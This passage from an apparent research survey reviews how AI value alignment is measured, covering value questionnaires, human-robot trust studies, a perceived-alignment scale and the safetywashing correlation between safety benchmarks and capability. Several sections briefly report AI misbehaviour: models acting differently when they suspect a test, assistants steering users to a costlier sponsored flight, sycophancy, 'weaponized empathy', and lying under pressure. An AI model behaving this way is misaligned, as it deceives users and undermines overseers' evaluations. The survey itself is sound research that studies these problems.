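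*GYROval* comes closest to answering these criticisms. Didenko and colleagues found reliability statistics for only three of 14 earlier instruments. They wrote 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible actions, and checked whether the ranking of 20 models stayed the same when the topic or the model's role changed. For 11 of the models, they also switched the language from English to Russian and varied the randomness of the answers. Scores sometimes moved by more than a fifth of the scale, but the rankings agreed much better than chance. Someone choosing between two models could use a stable ranking even if neither score meant much alone.

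The stability could still be partly an artefact of option order. Each scenario listed its options in a fixed order, and the option that counted towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that the researchers could classify. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore rank high under every condition. An early pilot found no substantial effect of order, but the researchers kept too few details to rule out a small one. They plan to repeat the test with the order reversed. They also did not give the scenarios to human participants, so the ranking can show which model is more secular, but not which is closer to any population.

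### From stated values to chosen actions

A questionnaire records a model's stated values. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) introduced ValueActionLens to compare these with the actions a model chooses. They combined 56 of Schwartz's values with 12 countries and 11 topics, such as health and religion, to make 7,392 cases. In each case, they asked a model whether it agreed with the value, then separately had it choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. A language model generated the actions, and people from the relevant cultures checked a sample.

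Shen and colleagues report "alignment rates" averaging 0.56 for the best of seven models and 0.18 for the worst, and describe the gap as alarming. But these rates are F1 scores, which ignore every case where the model endorsed a value and also acted on it. Suppose a model's statement and action both support the value in 75 cases out of 100, both reject it in ten, and differ in 15. Its statements and actions match 85 per cent of the time, but

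F1 = (2 × 10) / (2 × 10 + 15) = 0.57

These invented figures are close to the real ones for GPT-4o-mini, the best model, which had a mismatch in 15.5 per cent of cases. Across all seven models, the mismatch rate ranged from 14 to 19 per cent. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the uneven mix of answers lowers F1.

A mismatch doesn't always mean that the stated value was false. In one case, a model endorsed loyalty but picked an action described as publicly criticising fellow members of one's religious group when disagreeing with them. A loyal person might do the same if honesty mattered more to her on that occasion. The models also only picked descriptions of actions in this test.

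Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 47 Americans both Schwartz's questionnaire and a set of dilemmas based on Reddit requests for advice. Each dilemma offered four actions that served different values. Questionnaire profiles correlated only weakly with choices, at about 0.3 for the models and 0.4 for the people. Since the correlation was weak for people too, it doesn't indicate a fault specific to models, but it is a reason not to use a questionnaire to predict what either will do.

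The same experiment shows that a model can match the human average almost perfectly and still match many individuals poorly. In the dilemmas, the models' average profile correlated with the human average at 0.99. The models were almost identical to one another, whereas correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The 0.99 may also be partly due to the options, which language models wrote. If the actions that served power were usually less sensible than those that served benevolence, both people and models would have avoided them.

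Other instruments score free text. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) had models respond to 5,144 situations by rating possible responses one at a time, choosing between them, and writing their own. In one case, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, chose a different one when comparing them, and then wrote mainly about safety and regaining control. Among 17 model set-ups with complete data, the ranking of the ten values correlated at 0.73 between ratings and choices but only 0.43 between ratings and free text. Didenko and colleagues report a correlation close to zero between the separate 40-item questionnaire and free text.

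The scoring may explain the weaker match, since another program has to decide which values a text expresses. Two of the scoring methods agreed with another one on the main value in fewer than a third of the texts. Free text is closer to how people use chatbots, but a value profile drawn from it depends heavily on the program that scores it. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore report each kind of evidence separately instead of combining them into one profile.

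*AI and My Values* (2026) looks for the user's values, instead of the model's, in real conversations. Participants chatted casually with a chatbot and completed a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. A chat about a rodeo, for example, suggested that the participant valued stimulation and tradition. A system could use this approach to match an individual's profile instead of a country's average, although a single conversation reveals only the values that come up in it.

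### Training one value changes others

Developers who want a closer match might train a model on the values where it falls short. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how such training affects the other values. They trained four base models on single values from Anthropic's constitution, then tested them on scenarios in which two values conflict. They scored each rise or fall in how often a model acted on a value as a fraction of the largest rise or fall possible. For example, if a model acted on honesty in 60 per cent of scenarios and training it on kindness raises this to 80 per cent, the score is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. If honesty instead falls to 30 per cent, the score is −0.3 / 0.6 = −0.5.

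Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted these effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between a model's internal activity patterns as it applied the values predicted them much better, with a correlation of 0.45. This kind of method could have reached at most about 0.89, so most of the variation remains unexplained.

The result matters for profile matching because a questionnaire describes values in words, and how related two values sound to a survey designer may not match how closely they change together in a model. Liu and colleagues cite Ibrahim and others, who found that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A developer who corrects one part of a profile therefore has to measure the rest again.

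### When a model suspects a test

All of these scores come from tests, and a model may be able to detect that it is being tested. Didenko and colleagues discuss the concern that the wording of a questionnaire item can reveal what it measures, which lets a model give the socially desirable answer. Some models have also written during a test that they might be under evaluation.

If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because a model that behaves well only in tests would produce the same result. The model might have behaved just as well without that suspicion. Asking more questions of the same kind would make the score more precise but wouldn't remove the doubt.

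### A population's values as a target

Even a perfect profile only describes the values a population holds. Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA "a probe rather than a benchmark" and warn developers against optimising for it indiscriminately. They note that a closer match can be undesirable, for instance if a group holds racist views, and that no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

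A serious argument for matching is that a target taken from a survey at least comes from the public and not from one company. This matters because a model that millions of people consult could spread its developers' opinions, and Durmus and colleagues worry that such models will make people's beliefs more alike. Surveys are also a good way to find out whom a model neglects.

How closely a model should match people's survey answers depends on its task. GlobalOpinionQA includes a question about whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The Anthropic model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent, whereas 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians chose it. If a journalist asks what Russians think, the model's answer should reflect the 83 per cent. A student who asks for the arguments on both sides also needs a fair account of the majority's reasons.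 But if an official asks whether to postpone an election for the sake of growth, the survey doesn't show that the model should recommend postponing it.

The World Values Survey also asks whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. Suppose most people in a country say yes, and a company trains its hiring software to favour citizens in that situation. The software would match public opinion, but immigrants who apply could reasonably object that the survey reached few of them and that nobody had told respondents their answers would decide who gets a job. A majority can sometimes settle such a question legitimately, but it usually does so through laws that people can debate, challenge in court and repeal.

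## Alignment as users perceive it

A chatbot can match a country's average answers and still act against the wishes of the person using it. Some researchers therefore let users judge alignment. They either vary how well a system fits users' priorities and test whether a better fit increases trust, or ask users directly how well it fits.

### Searching a town with a robot

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, noted that other researchers had assumed a team benefits when the robot shares the person's reward function, but had not studied the effect on trust in detail. They built a computer game in which the participant guides a soldier through 40 sites in search of gunmen. Before each search, a drone reports the chance of a threat. A software adviser, which the researchers call the robot, then recommends either going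 straight in or sending an armoured vehicle first, but the participant makes the final decision. Sending the vehicle takes about 15 seconds, and going in without it reduces the soldier's health if a gunman is there.

The person and the robot each score an outcome by the formula

reward = −w × (health lost) − (1 − w) × (time lost)

but each has a separate weight w on health. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cooperative game, the person's reward function was the correct one by definition. Here neither is.

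Suppose the chance of a threat is 60 per cent, and an injury and a delay each carry a penalty of 10 points before weighting, as they did in the team's simulations. With a w of 0.5, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3 for going straight in and 0.5 × 10 = 5 for sending the vehicle, so the robot recommends going in. For a participant with a w of 0.7, the penalties are 0.7 × 0.6 × 10 = 4.2 and 0.3 × 10 = 3, so she would send the vehicle and might think the robot's advice reckless.

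Each participant completed three missions, each with a different version of the robot. One version assumed that the participant's weights matched its own. Another inferred the participant's weights from their choices but used them only to predict the participant's trust and behaviour, and still based its advice on its own weights. The adaptive version adopted the weights it inferred. The 12 engineering students in this first study trusted the adaptive version most, and its advice matched their choices most often. The paper's conclusion also mentions better performance, but the paper reports no performance results.

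*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports two later, larger experiments, also with University of Michigan students. In one, with 30 students, the robot started from an estimate based on earlier players, who cared more about health than time. In the other, with 24, it started by treating every weight as equally likely. The table compares the version that never learned with the adaptive one. The version that learned without adapting mostly produced results close to those of the version that never learned.

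| Measure | Informed start, never learned | Informed start, adaptive | Uninformed start, never learned | Uninformed start, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.65* |
| Choices that matched the advice, out of 40 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6* |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 3.7* | 2.2 | 3.6* |
| Workload (lower is easier) | 36.9 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 31.1* |
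| Team performance (higher is better) | 61.5 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 51.6 |

*The robot versions differed significantly on this measure.

Adapting to each person helped a great deal when the robot started with no information. When it started from a good average, adapting had no measurable benefit, and participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive version. The researchers suspect that its small adjustments made it harder to predict. Participants trusted a robot that started from the average and never learned (0.73) more than one that adapted from scratch (0.65). Different people took part in the two experiments, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that avoiding badly wrong weights mattered more than fitting each individual.

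Performance did not differ significantly in either experiment, even though the researchers scored it by each participant's own stated priorities. The rise from 45.9 to 51.6 could be real but too small to detect with 24 participants. Those participants still believed they had performed better with the adaptive robot, and found it less frustrating.

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, suggest that participants may have trusted the adaptive robot because it agreed with them rather than because it helped them do better. They usually had enough information to decide for themselves, so they acted in much the same way whichever robot they had. Only the adaptive robot learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway.

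That chapter reports the same 24-person experiment rather than a replication, but adds a simulation. A mismatch in weights hardly affected the simulated people's trust when the chance of a threat was 30 per cent, but reduced it sharply when the chance was 70 per cent. Trust was also low when the person and the robot were both extremely cautious, even though their weights matched. The robot recommended what was best on average, but the simulated person judged each recommendation by its result, so sending the vehicle seemed a waste of time whenever a site turned out to be empty. These findings depend on the rule for updating trust that the researchers gave the simulated people, but they show how a robot could share someone's priorities exactly and still lose that person's trust. The researchers also question whether a robot should always adopt its partner's priorities, since they may not be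 the best ones for the task.

### From 1,429 questions to 13

None of these experiments asked participants whether the robot shared their values. Hegemann and colleagues came closer to that question with their Perceived Value Alignment Scale. They define perceived value alignment as how congruent a person perceives a system's values, goals and preferences to be with her own, after interacting with it and observing its behaviour.

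Hegemann and colleagues began by collecting 1,429 questionnaire items from studies of related subjects, such as teamwork and shared understanding between people and AI. They reworded the items to fit any system and removed those that were repetitive, irrelevant or too specific, which left 274. Seven experts rated each item's relevance to perceived value alignment from 1 to 4, and the researchers kept the 106 items with an average rating above 2.5.

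About 600 people then each watched or read one of six scenarios and said how much they agreed with all 106 statements. The scenarios included a self-driving car, a photo editor and a care robot that enforced its purchaser's health goals against the wishes of the person it cared for.

The researchers used factor analysis to reduce the list. This method identifies groups of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. Suppose a school records marks in algebra, geometry, French and Spanish. Pupils who are good at algebra are usually good at geometry, and those who are good at French are usually good at Spanish, but marks in mathematics predict marks in languages poorly. Two underlying abilities, or factors, would explain this pattern better than one. Each subject has a loading on each factor, which is roughly how strongly its marks correlate with that ability.

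Two common statistical rules suggested six and eight factors for the alignment items, but Hegemann and colleagues chose two because a graph showed that each factor after the second explained much less variation. They then kept 15 statements that had a loading of at least 0.60 on one factor and no more than 0.20 on the other. After testing these on a new sample of about 260 people, they dropped two.

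Eight of the remaining 13 statements form a factor called value understanding, which includes the statement that the system "can put itself in my shoes". The other five form value manifestation, which includes the statement that the system "led me away from what I wanted". Users rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researchers reverse the ratings for manifestation so that a high score is always good. The total is the average of the two factor scores. An assistant whose users feel understood but reject what it does might score 4 for understanding and 2 for manifestation. Its total would be 3, the same as for an assistant that scores 2 for understanding and 4 for manifestation. Hegemann and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting both factor scores.

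People answered the statements within each factor consistently. Cronbach's alpha was 0.89 for understanding and 0.91 for manifestation, which corresponds to average correlations of about 0.50 and 0.66 between statements. The researchers did not test whether people give the same answers later, because they expect perceptions to change as people use a system.

### Values or competence?

A consistent scale could still be measuring something other than alignment. The manifestation score had a correlation of 0.67 with how reliable and competent people thought the system was, so either score predicts about 45 per cent of the variation in the other. Corrected for measurement error, the correlation rises to 0.76, still below the researchers' 0.85 limit for treating two measures as distinct. They had predicted a strong correlation because a system that produces the results someone wants will seem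 both competent and aligned. That is reasonable, but it means the correlation can't show whether people were judging the system's priorities or its skill.

The known-groups test could have settled this. Hegemann and colleagues showed each of 658 people one of four scenarios. In two of them, a self-driving car turned left across oncoming traffic, carefully in one and riskily in the other. In the other two, an AI travel agent received a request for a budget trip to London. It planned a trip to London, England, in one scenario, and in the other it planned a trip to London, Ontario, and ignored the budget.

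Scores differed between the two versions in each pair. The gap in manifestation scores was 0.81 standard deviations for the car and 0.96 for the travel agent, and the gap in understanding scores was 0.24 and 0.45. The travel agent's total scores differed by 0.83 standard deviations, which means a random person who saw the English itinerary would rate the agent higher than a random person who saw the Canadian one about 72 per cent of the time.

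But sending someone to the wrong London looks more like incompetence than a conflict of values. An agent that shared all the traveller's values could make the same mistake. Ignoring her budget is closer to a conflict, but both faults appeared in the same scenario, so we can't tell from the results how much each one lowered the score. The risky turn is a better example, because a car might put speed above safety. Even so, a viewer who thought the car had misjudged the gap could have given it the same low ratings.

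A more informative test would compare two travel agents that are equally good at finding real hotels in the right city, one looking for the lowest price and the other for the lowest emissions. If the scale measures alignment, travellers who care most about money should give the first agent higher scores, and those who care most about the climate should give the second higher scores. The care robot scenario in the earlier study did involve a conflict over whose goals to follow, but the researchers used it only to select statements.

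The scale's content raises the same doubt. None of the 13 statements mentions values. One of them, that the system "understands the world around us", could easily measure general capability, and another is about whether the user and the system have similar identities. Hegemann and colleagues reply that people can't observe a system's values and have to infer them from what it does in a particular situation. This is a good reason to ask about outcomes and actions, but it doesn't explain why a system that knows more about the world should count as better aligned.

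The two factors may also partly reflect how the statements are worded, since all five manifestation statements are negative and all eight understanding statements are positive. Stefana and colleagues warn that negative questions can group together merely because of their wording, creating the illusion of a second factor. In *The Development and Validation of the Epistemic Vice Scale*, 40 statements split into two factors almost entirely according to whether they were positive or negative. Hegemann and colleagues began the final round with one positive manifestation statement, about the user's influence over the system's decisions, but its loading was only 0.27 and they removed it.

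Wording is probably not the whole explanation. The two groups of statements ask about different things, and the faults in the scenarios lowered manifestation scores at least twice as much as they lowered understanding scores. Researchers could check this by reversing the wording of half the statements in each group and repeating the analysis.

### Why ask users at all?

Hegemann and colleagues argue that users can judge a system only by the behaviour they see, and that this judgement shapes how they work with it. A user may let an assistant answer her correspondence unsupervised if she thinks it understands her priorities, but will otherwise check every message. A designer needs to know what impression the assistant gives, even if that impression is mistaken.

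They also argue that existing questionnaires about trust or teamwork might miss a user's objection to what an assistant does. The teacher whose assistant refused a student more time could trust it to write clear emails on time, work well with it, and still object to the refusal. Asking users is also more direct than letting language models decide which value an action serves, as Han and colleagues did for household robots.

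Hegemann and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that users' perception of alignment generalises beyond the situations tested. Each participant judged one short scenario, and the study did not check whether that first impression proved right in a new situation. All the participants were English speakers in the United States or Britain. The researchers acknowledge that people elsewhere may expect different things of an agent, and that the scale needs testing with systems people actually use.

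### Showing people a portrait of their values

The Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit, which Yun, Su and Wang introduced in *AI and My Values*, takes much longer to use but yields more than a score. Twenty people chatted with Day, a bot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4, for about three and a half weeks on average, and completed Schwartz's values questionnaire. Then, in a long interview, each examined three things that AI had produced from the chats.

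One study used a map of the topics participants had discussed in their chats and how they seemed to feel about them. It also used a set of answers to questions such as "What does love mean to you?", written as if by the participant. Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, from 1 to 6, without knowing how it had been produced. For personal questions, imitations based on their chats averaged 4.83, and imitations of a person with opposite views averaged 2.27. Imitations with random values still averaged 3.70, so a middling rating may mean only that an answer was bland enough to suit anybody.

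Finally, the AI filled in the values questionnaire on each participant's behalf and explained every answer. In 63.6 per cent of cases, its answer was within one point of the participant's. This is a lenient measure, because a program that always answered 4 would be within one point of every 3, 4 and 5. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their own answers and five preferred the one based on the AI's.

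The interviews revealed problems that a rating of the AI's accuracy would miss. The AI concluded that one man did not care much about wealth, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab. He had rated wealth 5 out of 6 and found the reasoning forced. Another participant had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the AI gave it 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. When he read the explanation, he began to agree with the AI. If he had rated its accuracy at that point, the AI would have been credited with understanding his values when its explanation had changed his mind.

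Explanations also helped some participants notice they had misread a question, so changing their minds was not always a mistake. Yun and colleagues therefore say that they are studying perceived alignment, and that participants' reactions do not verify actual alignment. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values.

The toolkit has an advantage over the scale because it includes a separate record of what participants say they value. Researchers can compare a participant's impression of the AI with how closely the AI matched that record, although the record also has errors. One participant said he tends to shave off the edges when he answers surveys. The sample was also small and young, with an average age of 23. Because the toolkit takes at least four hours per person, a company could more easily give the scale to thousands of users and use the toolkit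 with a few of them to find out what the scores mean.

### When users approve of a system that works against them

The traveller in the London test could see that something had gone wrong, but many failures are harder to notice. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a study by Wu and colleagues of 23 language models whose operator had gently steered them towards a sponsored flight. Most recommended it, although it cost about twice as much as the alternative. A traveller who never saw the cheaper flight might reasonably report that the assistant had understood her and had not led her away from what she wanted, so it could score highly on both factors while costing her a few hundred pounds. The paper also tested four requests users could add to their prompts, and the best cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models. However, a user has to suspect a problem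 before she thinks of adding such a request.

Evidence suggests that users' approval can be a poor guide to their interests. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to real chatbot conversations that the researchers had flagged as potentially disempowering. These ratings record only first reactions, and people might judge the same conversations differently a month later. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites experiments in which people trusted and preferred sycophantic answers, which flatter or agree with them, even when the answers affected their judgement.

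A system could also use apparent agreement to change someone's mind. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) points out that a model might seem aligned because its manner is accommodating, even while it advances positions that challenge the user's beliefs. Yun and colleagues use the term "weaponized empathy" for a related danger, in which responses sound caring but serve to steer people or extract information from them. They note that a system can mirror someone's values perfectly and still act against her interests.

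The risk grows if developers train systems on users' impressions. Hegemann and colleagues suggest that future work could test their scale as a training signal, but warn that a system might learn to seem understanding without being so. They recommend combining the scale with measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression, and checking again after training that the scale is valid.

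Research on trust in machines offers a way to study the gap. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) argues that researchers need to measure both what a robot can do and what its user thinks it can do. If a user trusts a robot equally whether it grasps objects successfully 60 or 90 per cent of the time, her trust does not reflect its ability. Researchers could study the travel agents in the same way by comparing how much each one overcharged its users with how those users rated it. Ratings that stayed high as the overcharging increased would be measuring how agreeable the agents seemed.

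Even a well-informed user can speak only for herself. The scale's items are about "me" and "what I wanted", so they leave out everyone else the system affects. A passenger who is late for a flight might give full marks to a car that cuts across oncoming traffic, because it acted on her priorities, and the survey would not include the driver who had to brake.

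## When efficiency, revenue or capability stands in for an ethical claim

A car that cuts across oncoming traffic saves its passenger time, and time is much easier to measure than consideration for other drivers. Researchers who want to show that a system is value-aligned have a similar problem. Ethical results are hard to measure, while efficiency, revenue and general capability already have standard measures. A paper can substitute one of these for an ethical result in four ways:

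- Learning efficiency: the system needs fewer questions, demonstrations or samples to learn what someone wants.
- Operating efficiency: the system uses less time or fuel to do its job.
- Revenue: the system earns more for the company that runs it.
- General capability: the system knows more and reasons better, which raises its score on a test of something else.

Papers sometimes openly substitute efficiency or revenue for an ethical value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues named short travel time as one of the three values in their simulated road network. Engineers at Tencent and Kuaishou were equally open that by "value" they meant money. Commercial pressure may also influence alignment work less visibly. Smart and colleagues quote a critic, Dai, who argues that financial incentives often make such work "product development in disguise".

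### Learning quickly

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) used learning efficiency as a measure of alignment. They asked whether a program learns people's values faster and more safely if it judges the similarity of actions as people do. For example, if a person penalises a robot for stealing sweets, the robot should infer that other thefts are also wrong without trying them.

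The paper begins with simulations in which every action has an invented morality score. It records five things: the program's mean reward, how many immoral actions it took, how often it missed the best available action, how many steps it needed to learn the scores, and how many different actions it had to try before learning them. According to the paper, value alignment requires a high mean reward and low values for the other four, but the last two measure only the speed of learning.

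The researchers then replaced the invented scores with people's ratings and kept two of the measures, mean reward and the number of immoral actions. They wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, and 20 Americans rated the morality of each from 0 to 100. The average rating became the reward. Programs with more human-like similarity judgements did better on actions they had not tried before, with a correlation of 0.63 between human-likeness and mean reward.

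A program can score similarly on these measures whether it learns morality or the length of a description, as a control experiment by Wynn and colleagues shows. They replaced the morality ratings with the number of characters in each description, so a "bad" action was one with a short description. A program that judged similarity by length earned a mean reward of 80.4 and took about 31 bad actions in 1,000 steps. A program that used human judgements of similarity to learn morality earned 80.0 and took about 38. On actions they had not tried, the length program earned 44.3 and the morality program 71.3, though Wynn and colleagues attribute the poor result for length to a few unlucky divisions of the actions.

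As the researchers intended, this control shows that human-like representations don't help with every task. It also shows that a high reward and few bad actions mean only that a program has learned the scores it was given. The morality experiment concerns morality because of the 20 people's ratings, so any claim about values depends on those ratings. The study covered ten "human values", including honesty and compassion, but also how difficult an action is and how popular it would make someone.

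Counting immoral actions measures ethical behaviour more directly than counting steps, since a robot can hurt somebody while it learns. But the count treats every action rated below 50 as equally bad. In some experiments, the programs with more human-like judgements took more "bad" actions because they took many rated just under 50, even though they took far fewer rated near 0. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found the same problem in most safety benchmarks, with only 36 of 210 distinguishing between more and less severe harms.

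Wynn and colleagues warn against using their data to judge whether models are safe or moral. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that human-like representations help a program learn ratings like those in the data.

### How common is substitution?

No audit seems to have counted how often alignment papers make any of these substitutions. Smart and colleagues did not ask in their audit whether efficiency, revenue or capability had replaced an ethical result. McKinlay and colleagues sorted their papers by theme and by type, such as theory or method, rather than by what the papers measured.

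The nearest evidence concerns machine learning in general. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted which qualities the authors presented as desirable. They found that 96 per cent of the papers promoted performance and 84 per cent promoted efficiency. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

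The team also looked at how the 100 papers justified their projects. Sixty-eight mentioned no need in society, and 17 mentioned one without explaining how the work would help. The other 15 gave some explanation, but only four gave a rigorous one. Two papers mentioned possible negative effects, and only one of them discussed those effects. Annotators agreed moderately well about which qualities a paper promoted (a kappa of 0.45) and better about its treatment of social need (0.60) and negative effects (0.79).

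The audit suggests why substitution might be common, since researchers in this field have had plenty of practice at demonstrating speed and accuracy and much less at showing who benefits. But its figures don't measure substitution, because Birhane and colleagues use "value" for any property that people consider desirable in a thing of its kind. Someone who publishes a faster algorithm and claims nothing about ethics has not substituted speed for an ethical claim. The papers are also highly cited ones from 2019 or earlier, so they may not be typical of current work.

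### Measuring capability by accident

There is more direct evidence for general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety, including several for alignment and ethics, actually measure general capability. They use the term "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They combined these into one capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test scores on which the models differ most. This score captured about 71 per cent of the variation between models. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

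In an invented example, five models take two ability tests, with scores standardised so that 0 is average. When there are only two tests and they correlate positively, the method gives them equal weight, so adding the scores produces the right ranking.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Sum | Capability rank | Rank on an ethics quiz | Rank for resisting flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
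| B | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| D | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| E | −1.4 | −1.4 | −2.8 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of n models:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

On the ethics quiz, only A and B swap places, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For resisting flattery, the sum is 26 and ρ = −0.3. A developer who trained a larger model without doing anything about ethics could expect a better quiz result, but no such gain in resistance to flattery.

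The real benchmarks differed just as much:

| Benchmark | What it rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that a language model judges to be good | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that users vote for | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
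| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

The ability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so scores on the ETHICS benchmark correlated with general capability at least as strongly as two ability tests typically did with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. The Chatbot Arena result matters for win rates because people tend to vote for the more competent answer.

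Sometimes a score's formula explains why it overlaps with capability. The Brier score is a common measure of whether a model's stated confidence is justified, and a lower score is better. Suppose one model's stated confidence is always 90 per cent and it is right 90 per cent of the time, while another's is always 60 per cent and it is right 60 per cent of the time. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy, but the first scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955. A measure of calibration error alone, which would be zero for both models in the example, correlated at only 0.20.

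When a benchmark's scores correlate highly with capability, a better score is, on its own, weak evidence of progress on anything else. The benchmark may still measure something besides capability, since a more capable model may also understand moral considerations better, and companies that can afford the largest models may also spend the most on safety training. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, because random scores would have one too.

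### Do newer models show the same pattern?

Ren and colleagues tested models that are now old, but a single score still summarises capability well in newer ones. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that one component explained 79.4 per cent of the variation in its benchmark scores. It adds that this result is consistent with either one underlying ability or several that improved together over time. The same caution applies to safety scores. If each new generation of models gets more computing power and more safety training, capability and safety will rise together even if neither affects the other.

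Several later studies tested what models do rather than what they know, and found little or no benefit from capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reported a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's Chatbot Arena rating and its safety. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which puts models under pressure to lie, found that models trained with more computing power knew more facts but were less honest. The correlation between training compute and honesty was −0.60 across 27 models.

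In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models released in 2024 and 2025. Scores on two knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 with success at customer service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they expanded the second comparison from 21 models to 40, the correlation weakened to −0.16, a change that could be due to chance. So it isn't clear that more capable models behave worse in these scenarios, but there is no sign that capability makes them behave better.

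Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering honesty, manipulation and acceptance of human oversight, among other things. Models that did well in one category tended to do well in the others, and the factor common to their scores correlated at 0.72 with a capability index across 19 of the models. Alignment may have improved as models became more capable. The scoring may also have contributed to the correlation, because a response had to be helpful as well as appropriate to earn the top score, and helpful responses are easier for more capable models to produce.

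How researchers score a test can matter as much as the test itself. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, a test in which models decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Its headline score, F1, correlated at 0.76 with general knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly passed, calculated from the same answers, correlated at only 0.16. A rule that calls every record unsafe scored 0.69 on F1, higher than five of the 21 models.

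*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks using 53 models. Rankings on safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly. Accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, correlated more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Ren and colleagues had also found a correlation with capability, of 0.77, on the half of BBQ where the text supplies the answer. The correlation was −0.37 on the half where the text leaves the answer open and a model might fall back on a stereotype. Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model.

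"Around half" therefore describes one set of benchmarks and models, and it can't be assumed to hold for the benchmarks in use today. Finding out whether capability has replaced an ethical measure requires checking each score separately.

### Eleven papers side by side

The argument from a score to an ethical claim has four steps: (1) the score improved, (2) it tracks what named people value, (3) this holds outside the test, and (4) serving those values is justified. The papers below differ in how much of this argument they support.

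| Paper | Number reported | Whose values | Did people take part? | Steps the evidence reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues | Chance of finishing the right dish, up from 46% to 97% | A simulated cook's | No | 1 |
| Korecki and colleagues | Stops and waiting times | Simulated drivers' | No | 1, in some traffic |
| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (roads and fire) | 98–100% of rankings recovered | Written by researchers | No | 1 |
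| Xiao and colleagues (Kuaishou) | Overlap with the best-paying ads, up from 0.021 to 0.298 | The company's | As users, but nobody asked them | 1 |
| Wynn and colleagues | Mean reward and number of bad actions | American raters', averaged | Yes, as raters | 1, part of 2 |
| Blair and colleagues | 68% accuracy in predicting labels | Each participant's | Yes, 21 | 1, part of 2 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 85% win rate | Labellers' and researchers' | Yes, as labellers | 1, parts of 2 and 3 |
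| Santurkar and colleagues | Closeness to poll answers | The American public's | Yes, as poll respondents | 1, part of 2 |
| Bhat and colleagues (uninformed start) | Trust, up from 0.42 to 0.65 | Each participant's | Yes, 24 | 1, part of 2 |
| Hegemann and colleagues | Agreement with 13 statements | Each user's | Yes, 658 in the main comparison | 1, part of 2 |
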